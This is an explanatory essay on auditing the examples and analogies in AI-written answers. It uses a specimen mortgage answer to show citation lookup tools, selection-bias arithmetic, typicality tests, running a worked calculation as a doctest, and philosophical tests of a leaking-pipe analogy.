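The right label for a case depends on what readers will believe about it, however the model produced it. The Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) apply a similar test to American advertising. Two unnamed shoppers who praise a detergent in an obviously fictional commercial are not endorsing it. But if an advert appears to show real cafeteria customers filmed by a hidden camera, and they are actors, the advertiser should disclose that. A composite, which combines details from several real people, needs its own label, but a model can rarely name those people, so an auditor can usually treat the case as hypothetical.

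A case presented as real can be checked with the rule *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) uses to spot invented citations. The rule is to search with whatever identifying details the citation gives, such as a link or page numbers, or, failing that, with the title. The work counts as non-existent if nothing turns up or if the nearest match differs in at least two key attributes. This rule would have caught the accounting academics' Probuild case, which named a real company but got both Deloitte's role and the lawsuit wrong.

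Several programs now look up citations automatically. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five of them on 104 references from three scholarly documents. Thirty-three of the references had problems such as wrong titles, mismatched authors or a source that nobody could verify.

| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
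|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one bad reference, but it flagged half of the real ones. Nearly a third of the references in this test were bad, and its flags would be right less often in ordinary use, where bad references are rarer. If only 5% were bad and RefChecker performed equally well, about one flag in eleven would be right.

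*Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that another checker flagged 94 of 100 invented citations that had got past peer review at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The test included no genuine citations, so it doesn't measure how often the checker flags real ones by mistake. The checker mainly detects authors who match no real paper, and the six invented citations it missed resembled a real paper in both title and authorship.

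These lookups take little time or computing power. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a tool that runs in seconds on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection. But a lookup can't show whether a real source supports the claim, so it would have missed many of the errors in KPMG's report.

An unnamed couple gives the auditor nothing to look up, so the honest verdict is "unverifiable" rather than "false".

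### Why a true example can be weak evidence

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) describes a case where you don't know whether a coin comes up heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully tells you that flips 4, 6 and 9 were heads. He shows that your conclusion could be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

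If the speaker picked those three flips before seeing any results, the probability that the coin favours heads is 89%. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is only 6%. A writer looking for an example that fits behaves most like a third speaker, who reports three heads whenever there are at least three to report. In that case the probability is 59%, not much higher than the 50% you started with.

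The same reasoning applies to borrowers. Let p be the share of overpaying borrowers who clear their mortgage within nine years. The chance that a randomly chosen borrower didn't is 1 − p, and the chance that none of n borrowers did is (1 − p)ⁿ. A writer who can search n borrowers therefore finds at least one supporting case with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of borrowers fit an example and a writer looks at 100 borrowers chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one who fits is 87%. The writer will probably find a true example even though 98% of borrowers don't fit it.

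The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly the example supports the hypothesis that half of overpayers finish this fast over the hypothesis that 2% do. It is the probability of seeing the example under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. If the writer chose one borrower at random, the ratio is 0.5/0.02 = 25. If the writer searched 100 borrowers for one who finished this fast, it is about 1/0.87, or 1.15.

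| Borrowers the writer could search | Chance of a supporting case if p = 0.02 | Chance if p = 0.5 | Likelihood ratio | Belief that p = 0.5, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a random case) | 2% | 50% | 25 | 96% |
| 10 | 18% | 99.9% | 5.5 | 85% |
| 100 | 87% | almost 100% | 1.15 | 54% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1.00 | 50% |

Every row could describe the same couple, with every detail correct. An example found by searching still proves that it's possible to pay off a mortgage in nine years.

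A language model doesn't search a list of borrowers this way, but its training text contains far more than 100 of them, and a request for an example prompts it to produce one that fits. If it makes the couple up, it would have done so whatever the true share was, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the example is no evidence about that share.

More examples strengthen a claim only if the writer searched a small pool of cases. If 2% of borrowers fit the claim, a writer who searches 100 has about a 5% chance of finding five who do, so finding five would be quite strong evidence that the true share is higher. A writer who searches 1,000 is almost certain to find five. Slate Star Codex's *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015) illustrates the problem with large pools through a long run of news stories about cardiologists who committed fraud, harassment and worse, then says that, as far as its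 author knows, cardiologists are as ethical as anyone else. It adds that in a population of over a billion, a trait found in one person in a thousand gives a million true examples.

Readers who allow for a writer's selection of examples can still be less well informed because of it. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) models a sender who tells only true anecdotes but picks them to push a receiver in one direction. In equilibrium the receiver allows for the bias, so the sender doesn't shift the receiver's beliefs on average. But the receiver learns less, because the extreme anecdotes the sender picks are a less precise guide to the facts than ordinary ones. An auditor therefore has to bring in information from outside the example.

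### Testing typicality

The most direct test is to look up the base rate. The auditor also needs a standard for "typical", and mortgage advertising has one. Under *MCD financial promotions* (2017), a rule from Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, an example of a loan's cost is "representative" only if the lender reasonably expects at least 51% of the borrowers who respond and take out the loan to pay the advertised rate or less. The rule covers the cost of borrowing, not the benefit of overpaying, but a writer could apply the same test to any outcome by asking whether at least half of the people in that situation would do as well.

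If the examples aren't typical, the Federal Trade Commission's remedy is to state the result that people can generally expect. In its example, a heat pump advert features three customers who save $100, $125 and $150 a month, although fewer than 20% of buyers save $100 or more. Even if 20% did, the chance that three randomly chosen customers would all save at least $100 would be under 1%, but a company that could pick from 20 customers would have about a 79% chance of finding three who did.

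Adding "Results not typical" doesn't fix the advert. The Commission tested that label and a stronger one on other adverts with testimonials, and neither did enough to stop people from taking the results as representative. Similarly, in the 1980 welfare experiment, telling people that a case was atypical made little difference. The Commission recommends giving a figure instead, such as "the average homeowner saves $35 per month".

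The guides also describe several ways that figure can mislead. A few extreme cases can pull up an average, so if users of a diet product lose 15 pounds on average but half lose 8 or less, the advert should give the 8-pound figure. An average for people who finish a six-month programme misleads if four-fifths of those who start it drop out. Savings from a warm region may not apply in a cold one. An auditor who finds a base rate should therefore check which people it covers before comparing it with the example.

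Often nobody has published a base rate, and the next best test is to search for counterexamples. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) defines one formally. A claim has conditions H and a conclusion P, and asserts that H(x) implies P(x) for every x. A counterexample is a case that meets the conditions but not the conclusion:

H(x*) is true and P(x*) is false

A counterexample to the claim "overpaying your mortgage saves you money" would be a borrower whose early repayment charge exceeded the interest saved. One such borrower refutes the claim as a universal rule. If the claim is only that overpaying usually saves money, neither one example nor one exception proves much, so the auditor has to look equally hard for both kinds of case and count them. A web search is a poor way to count them, since unusual outcomes are more likely to get written up.

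Software can do part of the auditing when an example reports a trend. *MithraDetective* (Nagafuchi, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that scores how well a full set of data supports a reported trend and suggests better-supported alternatives. If an answer says that crime fell in a city between 2019 and 2022, an auditor can try other start and end years. If most of them show a rise, the writer's choice of years produced the fall. *Finding Convincing Views to Endorse a Claim* (2024) also warns of the opposite mistake, which is relying on a figure for a whole population that may not hold within important groups.

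Proving that a writer cherry-picked is much harder. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studied counterfactual explanations, which describe what change to an input would have altered a model's decision. Even assuming an auditor can see a great deal, cherry-picked explanations could look just like ordinary variation. The paper recommends setting constraints before generating the explanations. For a writer, that could mean choosing a selection rule first, such as "the borrower with the median saving", and using whatever case it yields.

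An auditor with access to the model can also test what it tends to produce by asking for the same example many times, in separate conversations, and comparing the results with a reference distribution. Researchers used this method to show that GPT-4's imaginary patients were skewed. If 60% of real patients with a disease are women, 100 fairly drawn patients should include roughly 50 to 70 women, so a count of 97 is clearly wrong. A sample of 1,000 should include roughly 570 to 630.

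The reference distribution has to come from published data. A model may give the right percentage and still not follow it when generating examples. *D-Models and E-Models* (2026) distinguishes the distribution specified in the prompt, the probabilities the model assigns to each word, and the results it produces. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trains models to sample more closely from the distribution they are given. After training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters matched the stated distributions more closely than an 8-billion-parameter model without this training. This could make generated cases more representative, but only if the stated distribution is correct.

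### Testing the support link

Claim-extraction software tends to drop the link between an example and the claim it is meant to support, so the auditor should write that link out as a full sentence. For the couple in Leeds, it might be "This couple paid less interest because they overpaid." The auditor can then ask whether the case would look the same if the claim were false. If so, the case doesn't support the claim.

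The Federal Trade Commission's guides include a case that is true and detailed but doesn't show that the product caused the result. Someone drank two diet shakes a day, ate only raw vegetables, exercised for six hours a day and went from 250 pounds to 140 in six months. The Commission accepts that the description makes clear how exceptional the circumstances were, but the advertiser must still have evidence that the shakes work and that diet and exercise weren't the only causes of the weight loss. The vegetables and exercise might have led to much the same weight loss without the shakes.

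This step is the hardest to automate because it usually requires judgement about causes. When an example fails, an auditor who writes out the link can often see at once that it concerns something else.

### Running the example

Programmers have long checked worked cases in documentation by running them. Python's *doctest* looks for text that resembles an interactive session, runs the code and compares the output with what the documentation shows. In an example from its manual, the documentation gives the factorial of 6 as 120, and the tool reports that the answer is 720. The wrong number is the factorial of 5, so it would look familiar to anyone skimming the page.

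An example can pass such a test even if the text beside it states the wrong result. According to Rust's *Documentation tests*, an example in the Rust language passes if it compiles and runs without crashing. The test doesn't check the result unless the author adds a line that stops the program when the result differs from the expected one. Authors can also mark an example so that the tool compiles it without running it, or ignores it. In one published run, testing all the examples in Rust's core library took only 102 seconds.

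The specimen mortgage calculation can go through the same kind of check. The three lines near the top of this program state the answer's claim, rounded to the nearest £100:

```python
def interest(loan, rate, years, extra):
    """
    >>> saved = interest(200000, 0.05, 25, 0) - interest(200000, 0.05, 25, 100)
    >>> round(saved, -2)
    30000.0
    """
    r, months = rate / 12, years * 12
    payment = loan * r / (1 - (1 + r) ** -months) + extra
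    total = 0
    while loan > 0.01:
        charge = loan * r
        total += charge
        loan = max(0, loan + charge - payment)
    return total
```

The program adds a month's interest to the debt, subtracts the payment, and repeats until the debt is gone. The test fails, because the saving is 24500.0 and not 30000.0. A formula provides a second check. If L is the loan, r the monthly rate and M the monthly payment, the number of months is

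−ln(1 − Lr/M) / ln(1 + r)

With M = £1,269, this gives 257 months, the same as the program. The two methods need to be independent, because if the model that wrote the answer also writes the test, it may multiply £100 by 300 months in both, and the test will pass.

Human writers make these mistakes too. Slate Star Codex estimates that someone who described a million robberies, one every ten seconds for twelve hours a day, could keep going for four months. At 4,320 robberies a day, they would need 231 days, or nearly eight months. Four months would be about right for twenty-four hours a day. The error doesn't undermine the essay's argument, so an auditor who finds an error should also ask whether it matters.

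Broken examples are common in code documentation. *Code2Doc* (2025) built a dataset from existing projects and reports that most of the examples it collected were incomplete, outdated or incorrect. *DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,267 documentation updates by seven AI agents and found a non-working example in 2.5% of updates, invented content in 6.1% and technical inaccuracies in 36.6%. Not every update needed an example, so the failure rate per example may be higher than 2.5%. Even so, just running the examples would probably have missed most of the inaccuracies.

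Readers don't reliably catch these errors. *Improving Examples in Web API Specifications using Iterated-Calls In-Context Learning* (2025) gave people AI-written examples of requests to online services. Most participants copied an example into a request at least once, and they tended to trust the examples blindly.

Running an example's code can also raise false alarms. In *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?*, Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar (2025) tested 42,546 popular notebooks, which are documents that mix text with runnable code. About 81.5% failed when run as published, but only 21.3% had errors that the researchers considered beyond repair. Many of the other failing notebooks lacked a data file or software package that the author presumably had.

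For one notebook, a language model generated a stand-in for a missing data file, and all 24 blocks of code then ran. This shows that the code can run, but not that it gives the author's results on the author's data. Another notebook displayed valid output even though a function it needed was missing from the page, so a printed result doesn't prove that the code above it produced that result.

Newer tools try to test the prose around an example. *CASCADE* (2026) uses a language model to turn a function's documentation into tests. If the tests still don't compile after three repair attempts, the tool reports no inconsistency, so a clean result may only mean that it couldn't test anything.

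Many documentation errors involve no code that can be run, so the system in *READU* (Baek, Krampf and Pradel, 2026) instead looks for a specific fact that contradicts the documentation, either in the project's own code or in outside software it relies on. On 6,000 recent changes to six projects, including Linux, it found 244 genuine errors, and 75% of its alerts were right. Checking each change cost less than one cent and took less than a minute. Baek and colleagues didn't measure how many errors the system missed.

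READU's method could work for ordinary explanations because each alert pairs a statement with the fact that contradicts it, so a person can check it quickly. But READU can find most of the relevant facts in the software project itself, while checking an answer about mortgages would require finding most of them elsewhere.

### Auditing the mortgage answer

The specimen presents the couple in Leeds as real but gives no names, date or source, so the audit could stop at the second step. But suppose an editor finds them and they confirm the nine years. To repay a £200,000 loan at 5% in nine years instead of 25, they would have had to pay about £2,303 a month, £1,134 more than the standard payment.

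Few borrowers seem to do anything like that. According to IFA Magazine's *the regions where homeowners are saving the most*, users of Sprive, a mortgage overpayment app, overpay by an average of £34 a month in Wales and £61 in London. Its users are probably keener to overpay than most borrowers, although the figures may leave out large payments made directly to a lender. The couple may instead have had a small loan. An extra £100 a month would clear a 25-year loan in nine years only if the loan were about £17,600, so a reader who links the couple's nine years to the £100 in the next sentence will be badly misled.

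The example mostly supports the claim, because a couple who finish early by overpaying do pay less interest, though early repayment charges could reduce the benefit. IFA Magazine's *Mortgage overpayments on the rise* reports that Santander's customers can overpay up to 10% of the outstanding capital without incurring these charges. If a similar limit applied each year, this couple would exceed it once their debt fell below about £136,000, after a little over three years.

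An editor could replace the couple with an openly hypothetical case: "Suppose a couple owe £200,000 at 5% over 25 years and pay an extra £1,134 a month. They would finish in nine years and save about £102,000 in interest, before any charges." This version doesn't depend on a real couple, and it shows readers the monthly overpayment needed to finish in nine years.

The next figure, £30,000, should be about £24,500. Published calculations of this kind are just as easy to check. The same IFA Magazine article says the Welsh borrowers, who owe £168,058 at 4.23%, are on track to save £7,320. The program above gives almost exactly that if we assume a 25-year term. For London it gives about £12,470, compared with £12,660 in the article, a gap small enough to come from averaging across borrowers.

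The whole audit might take a person half an hour, mostly spent looking for base rates. That would cost about $14 at the average hourly rate that editors reported to Borel and colleagues. Rerunning the calculation costs almost nothing, so a publisher with little money could do that for every example and research typicality only for those that readers are likely to act on.

However, correct arithmetic can still mislead if the inputs are unrealistic. The saving from an extra £100 a month on the same £200,000 loan depends heavily on the interest rate:

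| Interest rate | Interest saved |
|---|---|
| 4.1% | £18,600 |
| 5% | £24,500 |
| 5.75% | £30,000 |

The specimen's £30,000 total is wrong at 5% but right at 5.75%. An auditor who tried 5.75% by mistake would pass it. A writer could also correct the sentence by changing the rate instead of the total, but the example would then fit few borrowers. The FCA's *Commentary on Mortgage lending statistics Q2 2026* shows that 94.5% of new lending, by value, was at rates less than two percentage points above Bank Rate, the Bank of England's main interest rate. Mortgage Soup's *Nearly 900,000 borrowers lock in mortgage deals early* put Bank Rate at 3.75% when those figures came out, so nearly all new lending was at rates below 5.75%.

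Even the corrected £24,500 may be too high for many readers, since the app's users pay about 4.1% on average and would save nearer £18,600. A program that only checks the arithmetic would accept all three rows of the table. The auditor also has to apply the typicality test to the example's hypothetical borrower, by comparing the inputs with those of real borrowers.

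## How to audit analogies

The mortgage answer still contains one unchecked sentence: "A mortgage is like a leaking pipe, because the longer you leave it, the more you lose." No mortgage is literally a pipe, so an auditor has to check what a reader might come to believe about mortgages because of the comparison. This takes five steps:

1. *Write out the mapping* between the source and the target.
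2. *List the inferences.* Add whatever else readers know about the source and might carry over.
3. *Restate each inference* as a direct claim about the target, without mentioning the source.
4. *Verify those claims* like any others.
5. *State where the comparison fails.*

Comparing an electric circuit to water flowing through pipes shows how an analogy can mostly survive this. Voltage corresponds to pressure and current to the flow of water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) points out that the two systems obey laws of the same form:

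voltage difference = current × resistance

pressure difference = rate of flow × a constant

A reader who knows that more pressure pushes more water through a pipe may infer that a higher voltage drives a larger current through the same wire, which is true. But the reader also knows that water pours out of a cut pipe. Restating that for electricity gives "electricity pours out of a cut wire", which is false, because cutting the wire stops the current. The writer can keep the analogy and add a sentence about cut wires.

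### Choosing which inferences to test

Readers could carry over almost anything they know about pipes, so the auditor needs a way to find the inferences most likely to be wrong. Philosophers have studied the similar problem of how to judge an argument that uses known similarities between two things to predict another similarity.

The philosopher Mary Hesse set out arguments by analogy in a table with two columns, one for the source and one for the target. The economist John Maynard Keynes had earlier named the kinds of entry. The *positive analogy* is what we know the source and target share, and the *negative analogy* is how we know they differ. The *neutral analogy* is the set of facts about the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target.

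In an explanation, the neutral analogy depends on the reader. Electricians know that cutting a wire stops the current, so for them this difference from water pipes belongs to the negative analogy. A beginner who doesn't know this may assume that electricity leaks from a cut wire as water does from a cut pipe.

Counting similarities is a poor way to test an analogy. For example, microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which might suggest that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars is freezing today, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold makes life harder, so the analogy is a weaker argument for life on Mars today than for life on Mars back then.

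Hesse required the features shared by the two cases to be causally connected, in the source case, to the feature being inferred in the other. She also rejected analogies that fail in some essential respect. The causal requirement seems too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between those properties and the one he predicted, but the argument was still a good reason to test the prediction by experiment.

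Paul Bartha, another philosopher, loosened the requirement. He asks for a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the conclusion, which can be a cause but also, for example, a mathematical proof. There must also be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target. An auditor can apply this by asking why the conclusion is true of the source and whether that reason applies to the target.

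Walton (2014), in *Argumentation Schemes for Argument from Analogy*, lists three critical questions:

- Do the two cases differ in ways that undermine the comparison?
- Is the conclusion right even for the source?
- Does another similar case lead to a different conclusion?

Walton discusses Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument about abortion. In it, you wake up to find that music lovers have kidnapped you and connected your kidneys to a sick violinist, who needs them for nine months. Thomson argues that if you have the right to unplug yourself, a pregnant woman has the right to end her pregnancy. But you did nothing to cause the violinist's dependence on you, so Walton thinks the analogy still supports her conclusion, but only where the woman had no choice about becoming pregnant, as in cases of rape.

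Many of the arguments these philosophers discuss concern open questions, such as whether other planets have life. For such questions, an analogy can be useful just by showing that an idea is worth investigating. Explanations usually cover what experts already know, so plausibility isn't enough, and the auditor can often look up the answer. The philosopher John Norton argues that no general rule makes an analogical inference sound and that its support comes from particular facts about the target. This is a good reason to verify the restated claims even when the mapping looks excellent.

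### Auditing the leaking pipe

The most natural mapping matches the escaping water to interest and the repair to overpaying.

| Leaking pipe | Mortgage | Part of the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Water escapes until someone repairs the pipe | Interest builds up until the borrower repays the loan | Positive |
| A partial repair slows the leak | An overpayment reduces the interest | Positive |
| A neglected leak tends to get worse | With normal payments, the monthly interest falls | Negative |
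| Waiting earns the owner next to nothing | Money kept back can earn interest in savings | Neutral for a reader who hasn't thought of savings |

The third row implies that the monthly loss grows if the borrower makes only the normal payments. This is false for the example loan, where the interest is £833 in the first month and about £616 ten years later.

The fourth row matters more. Readers may infer that delay always loses money, whatever the same money could earn in savings. Suppose a borrower has £1,000 and waits *t* years before using it to reduce the mortgage. If *r* is the yearly mortgage rate and *s* is the yearly savings rate after tax, waiting costs

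£1,000 × [(1 + r)^t − (1 + s)^t]

For a borrower with a 5% mortgage, waiting five years costs about £60 if the savings earn 4%, and £276 if they earn nothing. But a borrower who still has a 2% mortgage and can get 4% on savings gains £113 by waiting. Leaving aside fees, waiting loses money only if the mortgage rate is higher than the savings rate. The advice may well suit the borrower in the example, who pays 5%, but the comparison with a pipe makes it sound right for everyone.

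Bartha's test quickly reveals this fault. Delay is wasteful in the water example because the water is gone and the owner gets almost nothing for waiting. A borrower who waits still has the money, so that reason doesn't apply.

Walton's second question shows that the conclusion isn't always right, even for pipes. Someone with a slow drip on a Sunday might sensibly put a bucket under it to avoid a plumber's emergency fee. His third question leads to a better comparison, a hired van. You pay more the longer you keep the van, but keeping it makes sense if it earns more than it costs.

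The comparison also suggests overpaying before spending on anything else, which is bad advice for someone who has credit card debt at a higher rate or no emergency savings.

An editor could repair the sentence like this: "Like a leaking pipe, a mortgage costs you more the longer you leave it. But your money can earn interest while you wait, so first compare your mortgage rate with what savings would pay after tax." This is accurate, but the second sentence would be just as useful without the first.

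### Having a model score analogies

The May 2026 pipeline in *Teaching Through Analogies* produces educational analogies in four stages. A model finds a familiar source, lists the corresponding parts, and writes the explanation. Another model then scores the analogy.

Models are fairly good at writing out a mapping if they already have the parts. Given shuffled lists of the parts of both systems, the best of 12 models, Grok-4-Fast, matched every part correctly in 78% of analogies. In earlier research, GPT-4 scored 62% and people scored 86%. When the models had to supply the source's parts themselves, the best score was 47%. That score probably understates their ability, because a part counted as correct only if it closely resembled the reference answer, and an analogy can have more than one good mapping.

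The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each analogy from 1 to 3 on coherence (whether the pairing makes intuitive sense), mapping soundness, and explanatory power (whether it would help a learner). Seven graduate students scored 45 analogies, three for each of 15 concepts, in the same way.

| Quality | Agreement among the students (Krippendorff's α) | Judge's average correlation with a student (Spearman's ρ) |
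|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Mapping soundness | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Explanatory power | 0.38 | 0.51 |

An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Both measures are lowest for mapping soundness, which matters most in an audit. Since the students also disagreed with one another, the low correlation doesn't show that the judge was wrong. The students agreed somewhat more (α = 0.48) when they ranked the three analogies for each concept by usefulness. The judge's implied ranking correlated significantly with the rankings of six of the seven students, so the judge may be more useful for choosing between analogies than for approving one.

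Even a judge that agreed perfectly with the students could miss false inferences. Its prompt includes ten scored examples. One compares an atom to the solar system and gets full marks for mapping soundness and explanatory power, but Floridi and colleagues call the same analogy incorrect. Both assessments are understandable, because the analogy is right about the central nucleus but wrong about the orbits. The scoring rules penalise analogies that risk creating misconceptions, but they don't require the judge to list the likely inferences and check each one. Those steps would be easy to add to the prompt and worth testing.

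### Detecting false analogies

Another approach is to ask a model whether a text contains a false analogy. *Socrates or Smartypants* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) defines the fallacy in a form that a program can process: two things share one property, the first also has another, and the speaker wrongly concludes that the second has it too. In the paper's example, "kid" and "kidney" both contain the word "kid", and a kid grows into an adult, so a kidney should grow into an "adult-ney".

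Under this definition, people can identify a false analogy only if they know that its conclusion is false of the target. Everyone knows the conclusion is false of kidneys, but someone reading an explanation of mortgages may not know when it is better to wait.

Xu and colleagues tested how well nine models identify fallacies, using 502 joke-like Reddit posts as well as generated sentences. False analogy was among the three most common types in the posts. Models that reason at length were generally better at naming the type of fallacy, but they often flagged fallacies where there were none, so an auditor using such a model should expect false alarms.

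Older models did very badly at detecting "false equivalence", a related category. In *Detecting Fallacies in Climate Misinformation* (2024), Gemini-pro and GPT-4 labeled 256 texts. Their F1 scores for this category, which combine precision and recall, were 0.00 and 0.15 out of 1. GPT-4 found 12% of the cases and was right 20% of the time when it used the label.

Some of these errors may be less serious than they look. *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?* (2024) found that GPT-4 tended to label many fallacies, including false analogies, as hasty generalisation, which it defined broadly enough to cover them. A model that flagged the fault under the wrong name would still help an auditor. *Missci* (2024) had models classify fallacious premises that people had written out, and GPT-4 did well on most types but often confused false equivalence with ambiguity. This is weak support for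 restating an inference before checking it, because the tests differ in many other ways.

These scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable. The tests also used arguments and misinformation, where readers may already expect a trick, rather than explanations.

### Having a model ask the questions

A model can also suggest critical questions for a person to answer. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) gives the example of someone who was fine without sunscreen yesterday and concludes that you don't need it today. Good questions include whether today's weather is similar and whether your skin is like theirs.

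Researchers tested how well 11 models could write questions that challenge real arguments of many types, mostly from political debates and online discussions. Journalists and fact-checkers had judged whether reference questions could challenge the arguments, and automatic methods compared the models' questions with these. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced useful questions 57% of the time, averaged across three such methods. The true figure is probably a little higher, because a question with no match among the references counted as not useful.

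The models were much worse at recognising a useful question. Without reference questions to compare with, their agreement with human labels was at most 0.1, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human annotators had reached 0.54 with each other. A person should therefore choose which of the model's questions to pursue.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also relied heavily on one formula, asking what evidence supports a claim. That question would miss the fault in the pipe comparison, because there is excellent evidence that leaks waste water. *Critical Questions Generation* (2024) found that models' own questions tend to be about evidence, whereas questions based on theoretical templates like Walton's are mostly about how the premises relate to each other. It therefore makes sense to give the model the templates when auditing an analogy. The winning system in a competition on this task, described in *ELLIS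 Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), used them in its prompts and then had a model act as a "very strict" judge to pick the best three questions.

### Why justifying a verdict can backfire

Requiring auditors to give reasons for their verdicts may make them too generous. Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999), in *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy*, had people read pairs of short stories and rate from 1 to 5 how soundly they matched. In one story, a hawk gives feathers to a hunter whose arrows have none, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. In a truly analogous story, a country sells computers to a neighbour whose missiles keep missing. In a superficially similar one, a sportsman uses an eagle's own feathers to shoot it down.

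Some participants wrote down their reasons before rating each pair, while others did a crossword puzzle. In the first experiment, with 72 students, those who gave reasons rated the matches higher on average (3.8 against 3.4). In the second, with 128 people, the averages were 3.7 and 3.4. Sieck and colleagues reported effects of 0.85 and 0.60 standard deviations.

Giving reasons did not make people better at spotting false matches, and may have made them slightly worse. In the second experiment, people who gave reasons and people who did a crossword both rated true analogies 3.9 on average, but the group that gave reasons rated superficially similar stories 3.5, while the crossword group rated them 2.8. The decline in people's ability to tell the two apart was small overall, and statistically significant only in this experiment.

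People's written reasons suggest why their ratings rose. They listed six to eight times as many similarities as differences. They found the deeper parallels hard to describe and usually mentioned them only vaguely. Just writing out the first story from memory also raised the ratings somewhat, perhaps because it brought the shared details to mind.

This is a risk for the audit because writing out a mapping also means listing similarities. An auditor should therefore look for differences before reaching a verdict. Sieck and colleagues didn't test that remedy, though they suggest that more precise reasons might help. The model that acts as judge in *Teaching Through Analogies* also writes a brief justification before each score. Sieck and colleagues studied people, so their experiment can't show whether this makes a model score more generously.

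### When to leave the analogy out

Auditing the pipe analogy took a table, a formula and some knowledge of savings, but the analogy is only one sentence and adds no evidence for the claim it illustrates. An editor could reasonably object that it isn't worth the effort.

A shorter check is often enough. Walton and Hyra's *Analogical Arguments in Persuasive and Deliberative Contexts* (2018) argues that evaluating an analogy properly requires considering how people are using it. A comparison in financial advice that someone may follow deserves more attention than one in a passing joke. Meinertsen's *A Method for Evaluation of Arguments from Analogy* proposes a simpler method that uses the argument's general form and four core questions, and doesn't depend on a particular theory of similarity. An editor short of time could apply Bartha's test to just the most tempting inference, which was enough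 to find the main fault in the pipe comparison.

If even that takes too long, the editor can cut the analogy. "You pay interest for as long as you owe the money" is as clear as the sentence about the pipe, and doesn't suggest that delay always loses money. Readers may not miss the comparison, since textbook analogies did not improve geology students' test scores. Cutting an analogy does more harm when readers can't see the subject and have no other way to picture it. Beginners can use the water-pipe analogy to predict what a higher voltage will do, so it is worth keeping, along with the warning about cut wires.
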